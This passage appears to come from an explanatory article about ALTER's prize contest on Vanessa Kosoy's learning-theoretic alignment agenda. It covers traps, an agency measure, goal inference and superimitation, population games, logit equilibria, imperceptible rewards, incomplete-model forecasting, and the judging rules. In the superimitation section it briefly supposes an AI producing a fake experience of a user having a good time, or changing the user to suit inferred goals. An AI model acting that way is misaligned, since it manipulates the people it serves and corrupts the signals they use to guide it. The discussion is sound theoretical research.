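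Kosoy suggested starting with automata, simple machines with a finite number of states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query: how it responds to a given input, and whether a proposed model is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. An agent can answer the first kind by running a program. For the second, she suggested using failed plans. If a plan does worse than the agent's model of the computations predicted, there may be a way to turn the shortfall into a counterexample. The question for entrants was whether this leads to good planning. She also wanted the number of queries to depend on the length of a machine's description, which can be far smaller than its number of states.

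### The critical review of 2023

The February 2023 review covered the whole theory and advised newcomers to look elsewhere first. The reviewer, a pure mathematician by background, had chosen infra-Bayesianism because it seemed the closest of the alignment agendas to that training. The reviewer thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic, and saw that others with similar backgrounds, who were also the people most likely to enter the contest, were doing the same.

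One criticism was that, after the long definitions, very few properties had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents that AIXI lacks or that nobody could prove for AIXI. The theory did not yet address traps or AIXI's impractical need for data, and its results on games between several agents were preliminary. The reviewer credited it with handling Newcomb-like problems well and with improving on nonrealizability, though by an uncertain amount, and noted that only two people had worked on it for a few years. Kosoy apparently agreed that there was not yet strong evidence that the approach would be especially fruitful.

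A deeper doubt was whether a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. The reviewer compared the first dangerous AI to Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind in light of evidence, but only loosely approximated any ideal reasoner. Understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents better would not have helped the British generals predict his movements, or a schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen. Kosoy thought that real agents will at best approximate the ideal, but that the ideal will still offer useful insights into them. The comparison is a weaker objection if people design an AI on principles they understand, as she hopes they will, than if they have to make sense of one that emerged from training. The reviewer doubted that anyone would design such an AI in time.

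The reviewer also found the physicalist theory difficult. Its basic objects are sets of distributions over sets of sets, and calculating even the simplest example had been a huge struggle. Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood the original series of posts. The reviewer advised anyone still determined to work on infra-Bayesianism to wait for a more readable textbook, which might appear within a few months. Only about seven months remained before the deadline, so waiting would have used up much of an entrant's time.

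## Problems about irreversible mistakes, agency and cooperation

Entrants could work on traps, the agency measure, value learning or the conjectures about superrationality without first learning infra-Bayesianism. The problem on population games partly involved it, since ALTER wanted a study of how learning agents behave in these games and, in particular, how far infra-Bayesianism helps.

### Traps

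In the simplest trap, an agent can take action A or action B, and its first action fixes its reward forever. In world 1, A gives a reward of 0 at every step and B gives 1. In world 2, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose it takes A with probability p.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step of an agent that knows the world | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward per step of this agent | 1 − p | p |
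| Average loss per step | p | 1 − p |

The two losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, whatever p is. Every policy therefore loses at least half a point per step on average in one of the worlds, or 5,000 points over 10,000 steps. The bird that learned which lever was better lost about 30 seeds over the same number of steps, because it could always go back to the good lever. In the trap example, the agent learns which world it is in from its first reward, which is too late to act on it.

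Researchers who prove regret bounds usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. Kosoy objects that the real world has traps, since people can jump off cliffs. Other agents make the assumption even less plausible because they remember what the agent did. Every action is then in a sense irreversible unless something can erase their memories, in which case other parts of the standard theory fail.

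An agent can still aim for the best average reward under its own prior. If it gives world 1 a weight of 0.9, it should take B, which yields 0.9 per step on average. This goal, called *Bayes-optimality*, makes sense even with traps. However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that finding a policy that achieves it, even approximately, is NP-hard in general. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist. The problem remains NP-hard even when the agent considers only a few hypotheses, each a deterministic world with few states.

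Traps make planning harder because they make experiments dangerous. Without traps, an agent can experiment first and plan afterwards, since a badly chosen experiment wastes only time. If each experiment is fatal in some possible worlds, the agent has to decide in advance which experiments to risk and in what order. Twenty experiments can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and the best next step may also depend on every result so far.

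ALTER suggested looking only for the best *finite-state policy*, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out by reading each observation, moving to a new state and choosing an action. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 46,656 rule tables for a machine with three states, and a computer can evaluate all of them. For ten states there are about 10²⁶. Exhaustive search therefore works for tiny machines, and an entrant would have had to find out whether a better method exists for larger ones. A machine with three states can store very little information about past observations, so even the best one may perform badly.

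Another possibility is to accept a policy that is only approximately optimal, with a guarantee of how far it falls short. Theorists have worked out the best possible guarantee for many NP-hard problems. One such problem is to place as few guards as possible at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, and the Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. In 2023, Kosoy suggested that researchers might find a similar limit for Bayesian planning. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse". Limits that depended on the conjecture are now theorems, but somebody still has to connect planning to a problem of this kind to get a limit for planning. Kosoy also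 asked whether planning with traps might be harder than the NP problems, in which case she thought a tight result much less likely.

ALTER's other suggestion was to start from a policy known to be safe. For example, a woman on the shore of a frozen lake can drill into any ice within reach to measure its thickness. She steps only onto ice she has found thick enough, and from there she can test more ice. Eventually she knows every spot she can reach this way. Researchers can then compare her with the best walker who keeps to those spots, instead of with one who knows the whole lake. She may never reach an island behind a strip of thin ice, but the comparison does not count this as a failure.

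Kosoy calls this approach *expanding safety envelope*. It is difficult because real evidence of safety is rarely conclusive, and an agent with a rich set of hypotheses will always have some in which the next step is fatal. Kosoy expected that guaranteeing optimal behaviour for an agent that sometimes takes such risks would be intractable. She hoped for a more limited guarantee that would apply once the agent's beliefs come close to beliefs under which it can discover safe actions one after another.

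A reader of her article pointed out that people already handle traps in roughly this way, such as by poking an unidentified object with a stick or testing a frightening theory on one of its less dangerous predictions. The reader added that this works only in a universe regular enough for a harmless experiment to reveal something about a harmful one. The two-world example lacks this regularity, so a theory of traps needs an assumption that rules out such an example. Much of the work is finding an assumption that is both realistic and strong enough.

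### Measuring agency

ALTER's list began with Kosoy's definition of intelligence, which she later renamed an agency measure. It is meant to improve on a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted their essential features and turned these into a formula that applies to any machine. A policy's score is essentially its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

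Kosoy has two objections to this score. First, the Solomonoff prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. This choice usually matters little, because changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a constant, but no such limit applies to the Legg–Hutter score. In a sufficiently contrived language, the shortest programs describe worlds in which every action but one leads to permanently low reward. AIXI then repeats that one action forever and still gets the top score. Second, the score assumes that the reward is part of what the agent observes, so it can't be used to identify a system pursuing some other goal.

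Kosoy's measure instead asks whether a policy's behaviour has a good explanation in terms of a goal. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. For a policy π, the measure is:

g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum covers every policy π′ that serves the goal U at least as well as π does, given the beliefs M. The goal U is a computable function that assigns each infinite history a value between 0 and 1. M is a universal programming language, which represents beliefs through its Solomonoff prior. The "sup" means that U and M are chosen to make the difference in brackets as large as possible.

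The first term is large if π serves the goal so well that only a long program could match it. The second term is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs, and it penalizes contrived explanations. Suppose the shortest program for a mechanical bird's policy is 10,000 bits long. The figures in this table are invented.

| Explanation of the bird's behaviour | Shortest program that does as well, in bits | Description of goal and beliefs, in bits | Difference |
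|---|---|---|---|
| It wants seeds | 9,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| It wants to hop as often as possible | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| It wants to do exactly what it does | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The contrived explanation in the last row would fit any behaviour, but it scores about zero because describing the goal takes as many bits as describing the policy. If seeds are the best explanation, the bird's score is 9,000. A rock's policy is to do nothing, and the program for that policy is so short that the rock's score must be close to zero.

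Kosoy notes that a computable policy's score is never much more than the length of its shortest program, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the policy itself. She therefore reads the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. She also notes that there are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores in which nearly all the bits contribute. AIXI's score is infinite, since no computable policy does as well. Changing the language used to measure complexity changes every score by at most a constant, which answers her first objection to Legg and Hutter, but it also means that little can be concluded from a small score.

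Kosoy also posed questions that entrants could have started from. One is whether chance easily produces agents. Random processes create complexity easily, since a million coin flips almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of about a million bits. Kosoy conjectured that they do not create agency easily, meaning that if a program uses coin flips to generate policies, the policies' average agency score is not much more than the program's length. Another question is how high a finite-state policy can score. Writing down a machine with n states takes about n log n bits, which limits the score, but nobody had shown that scores anywhere near this limit are possible.

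One reader proposed a much lower limit, arguing that a short program could try all machines up to a certain size and imitate the best one, so no large machine would be hard to match. Kosoy answered that the program cannot work out which machine is best, because measuring performance involves the Solomonoff prior, which is not computable.

Kosoy accepted a different objection in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A program for perfect chess can be short, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation to the end. No computer could finish this calculation, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the perfect player's score can't exceed the length of this short program. The reader who raised the problem gave a general version, in which a brief instruction to search for an enormously long time yields a powerful optimizer with a low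 score. Kosoy replied that she regarded the version with unlimited computation only as a toy model.

She had already sketched a version that takes computation into account. It adds to the length of the program a penalty for the time and memory that a policy uses and for the time and memory needed to prepare it, much as one might count the resources used to train an AI as well as those used to run it. The penalty for time is logarithmic, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the total as n more bits of program. This version applies better to real machines, but the theory then needs a prior that is also practical to compute with, and nobody had a satisfactory one.

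### Learning what someone values

The measure suggests a way to infer a goal from behaviour. An observer looks for the goal that gives the policy its highest score, or nearly its highest, and attributes that goal to the agent. In the table, the observer would conclude that the bird wants seeds. To simplify the problem, Kosoy first holds the beliefs fixed:

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

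Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that nobody can deduce a utility function from behaviour alone, since too many goals fit any behaviour. Kosoy agrees that this is true of a rock but thinks that a strong agent's behaviour narrows down the possibilities. The disagreement depends on whether the best explanation is roughly unique and stays the same when the observer measures complexity in a different language.

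In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she considered the extreme case of a perfect agent. She conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable goals, meaning that it is the best possible policy for both, then the goals are *locally equivalent*. This means that for any given history there is a point such that, among all histories with the same steps up to that point, each goal is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a change of scale never affects an agent's choices, so no observer could rule it out.

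The conjecture is false as stated. Suppose an agent starts by going left or right. Its goal assigns at least 0.5 to every history that begins with left, and between 0 and 0.3 to those that begin with right, depending on everything that happens afterwards. The agent always goes left. Changing the goal so that every history that begins with right is worth 0 doesn't affect the agent's behavior. But no change of scale turns the old goal into the new one, because histories on the right that had different values now have the same value. After a reader asked about changes far from the path the agent takes, Kosoy gave a counterexample of this kind and called the conjecture "obviously false" in its original form.

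Another reader found a counterexample on the path itself. Its two goals depend only on how long a certain pattern continues unbroken from the start, but their values rise along different curves. For instance, a run of k steps could be worth 1 − ½ᵏ under one goal and 1 − ⅓ᵏ under the other. Under suitable assumptions about the prior, the best policy for both goals is to keep repeating one action, but no rescaling makes the curves match. This policy is so simple that its agency score is close to zero, whereas Kosoy was mainly interested in agents with an infinite score. The reader suspected that the problem would persist for such agents but had no example. Kosoy suggested repairs and thought that another version of the conjecture might be true.

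The first counterexample matters for AI alignment because an AI could face choices that its user never faced. For example, a powerful AI might have to choose between two disasters that its user has always avoided. The user's behavior shows a preference for the alternatives over either disaster, but it doesn't necessarily show which disaster the user considers worse.

Kosoy's intended application is *superimitation*, in which an AI is given another agent's policy and pursues the same goals more effectively. Inferring the goals would not be enough. The AI could presumably identify them exactly only if the original agent were perfect, and then there would be nothing to improve. If the original agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better. A model therefore has to specify what advantage the AI has over the original agent.

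One way to model the AI's advantage over the person is to give the AI more sensors and more ways to act. But if the person's goal is a function of what the person observes, the AI might try to give itself the experience of someone having a good time, which is not what the person wanted. Kosoy prefers to model the advantage as faster hardware, which lets the AI run computations that the person can't.

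Her full proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, also covers how the AI would identify its user. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would use infra-Bayesian physicalism to determine which computations the universe runs and the agency measure to determine which of them are agents. It would recognize its user as the agent with whom it has a short causal loop, for instance because the user reads its screen while it watches the user through a camera. It would discard any hypothesis that did not contain exactly one user. For each remaining hypothesis, it would infer the user's goal from the policy the user had before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user. It would then choose the policy with the highest expected value across these hypotheses.

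No part of this proposal had been proved in 2023, and Kosoy described it as informal. She advised starting with superimitation alone, in a simpler setting where the AI already has the right person's policy. Even in that setting, an entrant would have needed some replacement for the false conjecture.

### Population games

The agents discussed so far faced an environment that did not learn. When several agents learn at once, each has to predict others that are adapting to it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives some probability to whatever can actually happen. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

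The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Alice considers every opponent whose program takes at most 1,000 steps per move. To work out her best reply, she has to simulate many of these programs, which takes far more than 1,000 steps. If Bob does the same, neither player is among the opponents that the other considers. Raising the limit to a million steps doesn't help, because each player then has more calculation to do. John Nachbar proved a more general result of this kind. Roughly, if the players have enough strategies to choose from, they cannot all predict their opponents correctly and also respond in the best way to those predictions.

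Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a way around the problem using *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which themselves consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and the solution requires every agent to use the same one. Kosoy objects that somebody would effectively have to coordinate the design of all the agents in advance.

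Infra-Bayesianism could help because it lets an agent use partial knowledge of an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Alice's only hypothesis is that Bob never plays rock twice in a row. After Bob plays rock, she can play scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors, so she cannot lose the next round, however Bob chooses between the two and however much calculation he does. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post from a training programme in which Kosoy led a research group, compares such hypotheses to Newton's laws, which predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather.

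In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each infra-Bayesian agent can treat its opponent as Murphy, the adversary in the maximin rule. If the agents can randomize and each one's hypotheses include a suitable description of the game, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the worst-case guarantee may be too weak to be interesting. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma described below, a player can guarantee 1 point per round by defecting, while two players who cooperate get 3 each. A player who knows their own payoffs can secure that 1 point without learning anything about the opponent.

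Population games are a setting in which learning about others does matter. In each round, a large population splits at random into small groups that play a game. Players are unlikely to meet the same opponent twice, so they have no reason to build a reputation or take revenge. In the *mortal* version, each player dies after a round with probability 1 − γ, and a newborn with no memories takes its place. If γ is 0.99, players live for 100 rounds on average. Whatever the starting ages, the population settles into a state where 1% of players are newborn and about 37% have lived through at least 100 rounds.

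*Fixed points in mortal population games* proves that for any policies the players follow, some mix of memories across the population stays the same from round to round, even as individuals learn, age and die. The proof uses a theorem by Juliusz Schauder, which guarantees such a fixed point when a continuous rule maps a compact convex set to itself. The set of all possible populations isn't compact, because histories can grow without limit, so the proof is restricted to populations with the settled distribution of ages.

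In such a population, each player sees moves that look like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even a simple learner can handle that, such as one that expects the next game to resemble a random past game. If all players eventually find the best reply to opponents of this kind, the longer they live, the closer the population is to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof shows that a fixed point exists but not that a population ever reaches one. Under ALTER's topic, entrants could study whether populations that start near a fixed point move towards it, whether almost all populations reach one, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point. In evolutionary models of rock-paper-scissors, a population can cycle endlessly among the three moves. Kosoy argued that suitable infra-Bayesian learners avoid such cycles because each can learn to guarantee an average result of zero, and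 she hoped that something similar was true of games in general.

It is uncertain how much infra-Bayesianism adds, though. At a fixed point, the opponents can be described completely and correctly as independent draws from a fixed distribution, so an ordinary Bayesian learner can include that description among its hypotheses. Kosoy recognized that such learners might do well in this setting. Partial models are more likely to help before the agents reach a fixed point, while they are all still changing, but the theorems for that stage were missing.

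### Superrationality and thermodynamic equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who know they reason alike will make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. He called such players *superrational*. Kosoy wanted a version of this idea that also covers games in which the players' positions differ.

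Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, proposed replacing perfect maximizers with players who usually choose well but sometimes choose worse options. In a *thermodynamic equilibrium*, each player chooses a strategy a with a probability proportional to

exp( E[u(a)] / T )

where E[u(a)] is the expected payoff of the strategy against the other players and T is a temperature. The formula has the same form as the one physicists use for the chance of finding a particle at a given energy. At a high temperature, players choose almost at random, and as the temperature approaches zero, they almost always choose the best reply. At least one such equilibrium exists for every game and every temperature. Kosoy later used its more common name, *logit equilibrium*.

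This changes little in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where both players nearly always defect at low temperatures, but it matters when the game is repeated. Suppose the players meet indefinitely, and a point in each round counts for 99% of a point in the round before, so that 1 point in every round adds up to 100. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table gives a player's total payoff.

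| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 300 |

Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, since either would lose a point by switching to tit-for-tat. They would lose it only in the first round, because tit-for-tat also defects from then on. At a temperature of 2, tit-for-tat has exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, times the weight of always defecting, so it gets about 38% of the weight between the two strategies.

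Against this mix of 38% tit-for-tat and 62% constant defection, tit-for-tat earns 0.38 × 300 + 0.62 × 99, or about 175, while constant defection earns 0.38 × 104 + 0.62 × 100, or about 102. With a gap of more than 70 points at a temperature of 2, a player will almost never choose constant defection. Mutual defection is therefore not a logit equilibrium, because a small amount of randomness is enough to move the players away from it.

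The temperature must be neither too low nor too high. Tit-for-tat does better than constant defection if it makes up more than about 0.5% of the mix. At a temperature of 0.1, its weight against a constant defector is only about 0.005%, so mutual defection survives. If the temperature were in the hundreds, even a difference of 200 points would hardly affect players' choices. Kosoy's result concerns players who care more and more about the future, so the total at stake keeps growing. The temperature must also rise, to make the single lost point negligible, but it must rise more slowly than the total at stake.

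The comparison of two strategies shows that mutual defection is unstable, but it doesn't show where play ends up. In her example, Kosoy allows every strategy that consists of a first move and a fixed response to the opponent's previous move. One of these, unconditional cooperation, also earns 300 against tit-for-tat, so players would choose it just as often as tit-for-tat. But against an even mix of the two, constant defection earns an average of 302 and beats them both. An equilibrium has to contain few enough unconditional cooperators to prevent this. A small number of defectors can keep them rare, because tit-for-tat does much better against defectors than unconditional cooperation does. Kosoy claims that in the limit, the probability that the players cooperate forever approaches 1.

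She conjectured that the same is true far more generally. In any repeated game where the players' strategies are finite-state machines with enough states, every logit equilibrium should approach *Pareto efficiency* in the limit just described. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. If the conjecture is true, players who are neither copies of each other nor especially altruistic would avoid mutually harmful outcomes simply because they are patient and slightly random. Kosoy was unsure whether the conjecture should limit the number of states, and whether it extends to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face.

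The 2015 version of the idea replaced repeated play with a game in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program before choosing a move. A program that cooperates only with copies of itself can sustain cooperation. Two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium, but so do two copies of a program that cooperates with its copies only 10% of the time and defects against everyone else. Kosoy found that thermodynamic stability does not rule out the worse equilibrium. She compared the second program to an endless series of threats, in which players threaten to punish anyone who cooperates too much, anyone who fails to make that threat, and so on.

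Her solution was to cut off the tower at a finite level. At level 1, a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player's move instead of choosing a move. She believed mutual cooperation is then the only stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, but she did not publish a proof. She also asked whether the outcomes in other games are always Pareto efficient. In the comments, Kosoy explained that the exact payoffs matter. If defecting against a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, the players would average 3.5 points when exactly one of them defected, more than the 3 they get from cooperating. Both would then want to cooperate less often.

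Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked whether Kosoy's equilibrium differed in any important way from *proper equilibrium*, an existing concept in which players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. Kosoy thought the two might coincide as the temperature approaches zero. An entrant would therefore have had to check which results game theorists had already proved, as well as prove new ones.

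The conjecture also depends on whether a theory of superrational learners should build on classical game theory, a larger question that Kosoy left open. If it should, logit equilibria would be useful. She allowed that the two theories might be largely independent, or that learning agents might have no general reason to reach the equilibria of classical theory. She later came to favour a different approach, infra-Bayesian haggling.

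## How progress was defined and scored

Few of the eight topics came with a question that an entrant could simply answer, so ALTER defined progress more generally, as a substantial contribution to the mathematical theory of one of the topics. The contribution had to include a new theorem that was relevant to the topic and difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected mathematical definition that was relevant to the topic and had "an array of natural properties". An experiment, software or a philosophical argument would not have been enough by itself.

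"Difficult", "unexpected" and "natural" are matters of opinion, so ALTER named four earlier results that would have counted as substantial when they were new. Two are definitions that Kosoy and Appel built their theory on. Definition 7 of "Basic Inframeasure Theory" introduces infradistributions, and Definition 1.1 of the article on infra-Bayesian physicalism introduces the bridge transform. ALTER listed each together with the theorems proved about it, which suggests that a definition alone would not have won. Definition 7 includes ordinary probability as a special case, has two equivalent forms and supports a way of updating that never leads an agent to abandon its earlier plan. Properties like these are probably what ALTER meant by "natural". The rules required difficulty only of theorems, so these properties did not have to be hard to prove.

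The other two examples consist of theorems by Kosoy about agents that cannot see their rewards and forecasters that know only part of the truth.

### Rewards an agent cannot see

In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward along with each observation. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that have to find out how well they are doing. For example, an AI might have to ask people to rate its work, and it can't ask them constantly.

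Some problems of this kind are unlearnable. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button at every step. In one world, left earns 1 point and right earns 0, and in another, the points are reversed. The agent sees the same thing whatever it does. There is no trap, because it can switch buttons at any time, but it never learns which button is better.

Suppose that each step counts for 99% as much as the step before, that the first step is worth half a point in any case, and that the two worlds are equally likely. An agent that knows its world gets a total of 99.5 points. An agent that doesn't know expects 50, whatever it presses, so it loses 49.5 points by not knowing. Kosoy rejects the obvious fix, which is to replace the unseen reward with its expected value given the observations. That expected value is always half a point, so with this fix every policy earns 50 points and the agent's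 regret is zero. The agent would then count as having nothing left to learn, even though it is missing about half of the points it could have had.

The two outcomes have different rewards but no observable difference. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards only to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of each possible observation after every sequence of actions the agent might take. If no experiment could tell two situations apart, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

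She then defines a reward function on these states in two ways. The first definition is a function R that is continuous and *affine*. Continuity means roughly that differences which would show up only in the distant future can have only a small effect on the reward. Affine means that a lottery between two states is worth the average of what they are worth:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

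Here μ and ν are instrumental states, and the state on the left is μ with probability p and ν otherwise. For example, suppose a box has a button that works only once and lights a lamp with probability q. A reward of q is affine, but q² is not. Under q², a box with a 50% chance of lighting the lamp would get a reward of 0.25, while a fair lottery between a box that always lights it and one that never does would get 0.5. Nobody could tell the two cases apart with a single press, so they can't have different rewards.

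The second definition uses an experiment in which the agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any world. A fixed rule then gives the resulting record a score within set limits. The reward of a state is the average score of an experiment that starts in it.

Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions are equivalent. The average score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function. Conversely, for any continuous affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose average score equals that reward. The agent can therefore always get an unbiased estimate of how good a state was without ever seeing the reward.

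The converse is harder, because a reward may depend on several things that the agent can't test together. Suppose the box has a red and a blue button and allows one press in total. The reward is 0.7 times the probability that red lights the lamp plus 0.3 times the probability that blue does. The agent can press red with probability 0.7 and blue with probability 0.3, and score 1 if the lamp lights. Its average score then equals the reward, although it tests only one button. Kosoy extends this method to any finite number of steps. For a reward that depends on the endless future, she starts with an estimate that covers a few steps and adds a series of shrinking corrections that cover more and more steps. The experiment always ends, because it picks one of these terms at random and measures only that one.

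An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines, for example, a closed box in which an agent operates machinery that bends scrap metal into paperclips. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal. An agent that wants paperclips therefore has to work with the shutter closed most of the time, without seeing the metal.

Theorem 2 is a regret bound, which Kosoy illustrates with a robot that sorts balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and others solid silver. The robot can see the colour, size and position of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell by looking whether it is sorting them correctly. It can find out by weighing a ball, which takes time away from sorting.

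Let γ be the weight of each step relative to the one before, which was 0.99 in the example with the buttons. As γ approaches 1, there is a policy for which

Regret ≤ C × ∛[ (τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ]

Regret here is the average loss per step, weighted by the agent's prior over possible worlds. C is a fixed constant, and t is the longest average time the reward experiment takes. τ is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state. A trap would make τ infinite, so the theorem applies only when there are no traps. D₁ and D₂ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are.

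A discount of γ gives an agent a horizon of roughly N = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound shrinks like 1/∛N, compared with 1/√N when rewards are visible. For a million steps, this limits the loss to about 0.01 per step instead of 0.001.

The policy behind the theorem explains the slower rate. The robot picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then makes a measurement and starts again. If it works for L steps on average between measurements, it loses about 1/L per step to measuring. Over N steps it makes about N/L measurements. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so it loses about √(L/N) per step to its remaining ignorance. The table gives these rough estimates for a million steps.

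| Steps between measurements | Loss per step from measuring | Loss per step from ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

The best interval grows like the cube root of N, so the loss shrinks at the same rate. With only two metals, the robot could answer the question in a couple of weighings, but the theorem must also cover tasks with many unknown quantities and noisy measurements.

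ALTER's standard evidently didn't require a finished theory, since these results left several problems open. Theorem 2 assumes that the agent sees the whole state and is uncertain only about what it means, and Kosoy left the case of hidden states for later. She also warned that a second term, which doesn't appear in the limit, may be large in practice because realistic models have so many states. Another gap concerns an agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot should sometimes step in front of a bullet, but if it observes nothing after its destruction, all the worlds in which it no longer exists are the same instrumental state, whether or not the person survived. By 2023, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also noted that there was no simple, natural way to specify one of these reward functions, and she outlined an alternative called hidden rewards.

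Researchers in mainstream reinforcement learning have taken up similar questions. In 2016, David Krueger and colleagues studied agents that incur a fixed penalty to see a reward, but did not prove a regret bound. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which a human supervisor is sometimes absent or a sensor fails, and gives the first performance guarantee for its model that holds after a finite amount of data. This work is some evidence that the problem matters outside Kosoy's programme.

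### Forecasts from partial knowledge

The remaining example is Theorem 1 of *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), a paper on prediction without actions or rewards. In its setting, a forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and repeatedly predicts the rest. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over such sequences. It describes the sequence only partially, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses later did for environments.

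One of her examples is a sequence of binary digits that come in equal pairs, such as 00 11 11 00 11. The first digit of each pair may come from a source far too complicated to predict, but the second is always the same as the first. Another example is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random one 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is pointed at.

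Theorem 1 applies to any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, under a mild technical condition. It guarantees that there is a single forecaster whose forecasts, with probability 1, get closer and closer to every set on the list that contains the true source. This holds even if an adversary controls everything that a model leaves open and reads each forecast before choosing the next observation.

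Kosoy defines "closer" using the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one forecast into another. Without rescaling, the metric would make the theorem trivial, because after a million observations all forecasts agree on the first million, and the metric gives very little weight to anything later. Kosoy therefore rescales the distance at every step. In the example with the pairs, a difference in the next digit always counts as 1, a difference in the digit after that as 1/2, then 1/4, and so on.

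The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose the first digit of a pair has appeared and the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that the second will match. A gambler who knows the pattern pays 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the digits match, and makes a profit of 0.4. If the forecaster says 0.9, the profit is only 0.1. Over time, the gambler's total profit equals the sum of the forecaster's shortfalls from 1. If the prices prevent any gambler with limited losses from winning an unlimited amount, this sum must be finite, so the shortfall must approach zero.

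Kosoy then has to show that such prices exist. This isn't obvious, because gamblers decide on their bets after seeing the prices. A fixed-point theorem shows that for any single gambler's strategy, there are prices at which the gambler cannot make money whatever happens next. To handle infinitely many gamblers, Kosoy caps their losses and merges them into one, weighting them by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on to keep the combined losses finite. When the source is random, even a good bet sometimes loses, so her gamblers wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones.

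Kosoy adapted the general method from Garrabrant's logical induction, and "defensive forecasting" had used a similar idea in a simpler setting. A contestant could therefore have hoped to win by extending a known technique, if the extension was hard enough.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the forecaster might need a billion digits to detect the pairs. Kosoy also did not address how much computation the forecasts would take. Nine years later, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) improved on part of this for the narrower case of models that keep probabilities within computable limits, as the sensor model does. For these models, it proves that a version of Solomonoff induction equipped with a reflective oracle converges, and it bounds the predictor's expected total squared error in terms of the description of the limits. Such an oracle is an imaginary device, but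 the paper supports ALTER's view that Kosoy's theorem was a substantial contribution.

### Finalists and scores

Kosoy alone would choose three finalists. Kosoy, Appel, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, and Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, would then each score every finalist from 0 to 4. The finalist with the highest total would win, but only if that total was at least 12 out of 16. In a tie, the leaders would share the money. ALTER promised to announce the winner but not to publish any scores.

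A total of 12 means an average of 3 from each judge. The table gives some totals on either side of the line.

| Scores from the four judges | Total | Reaches 12? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | Yes |
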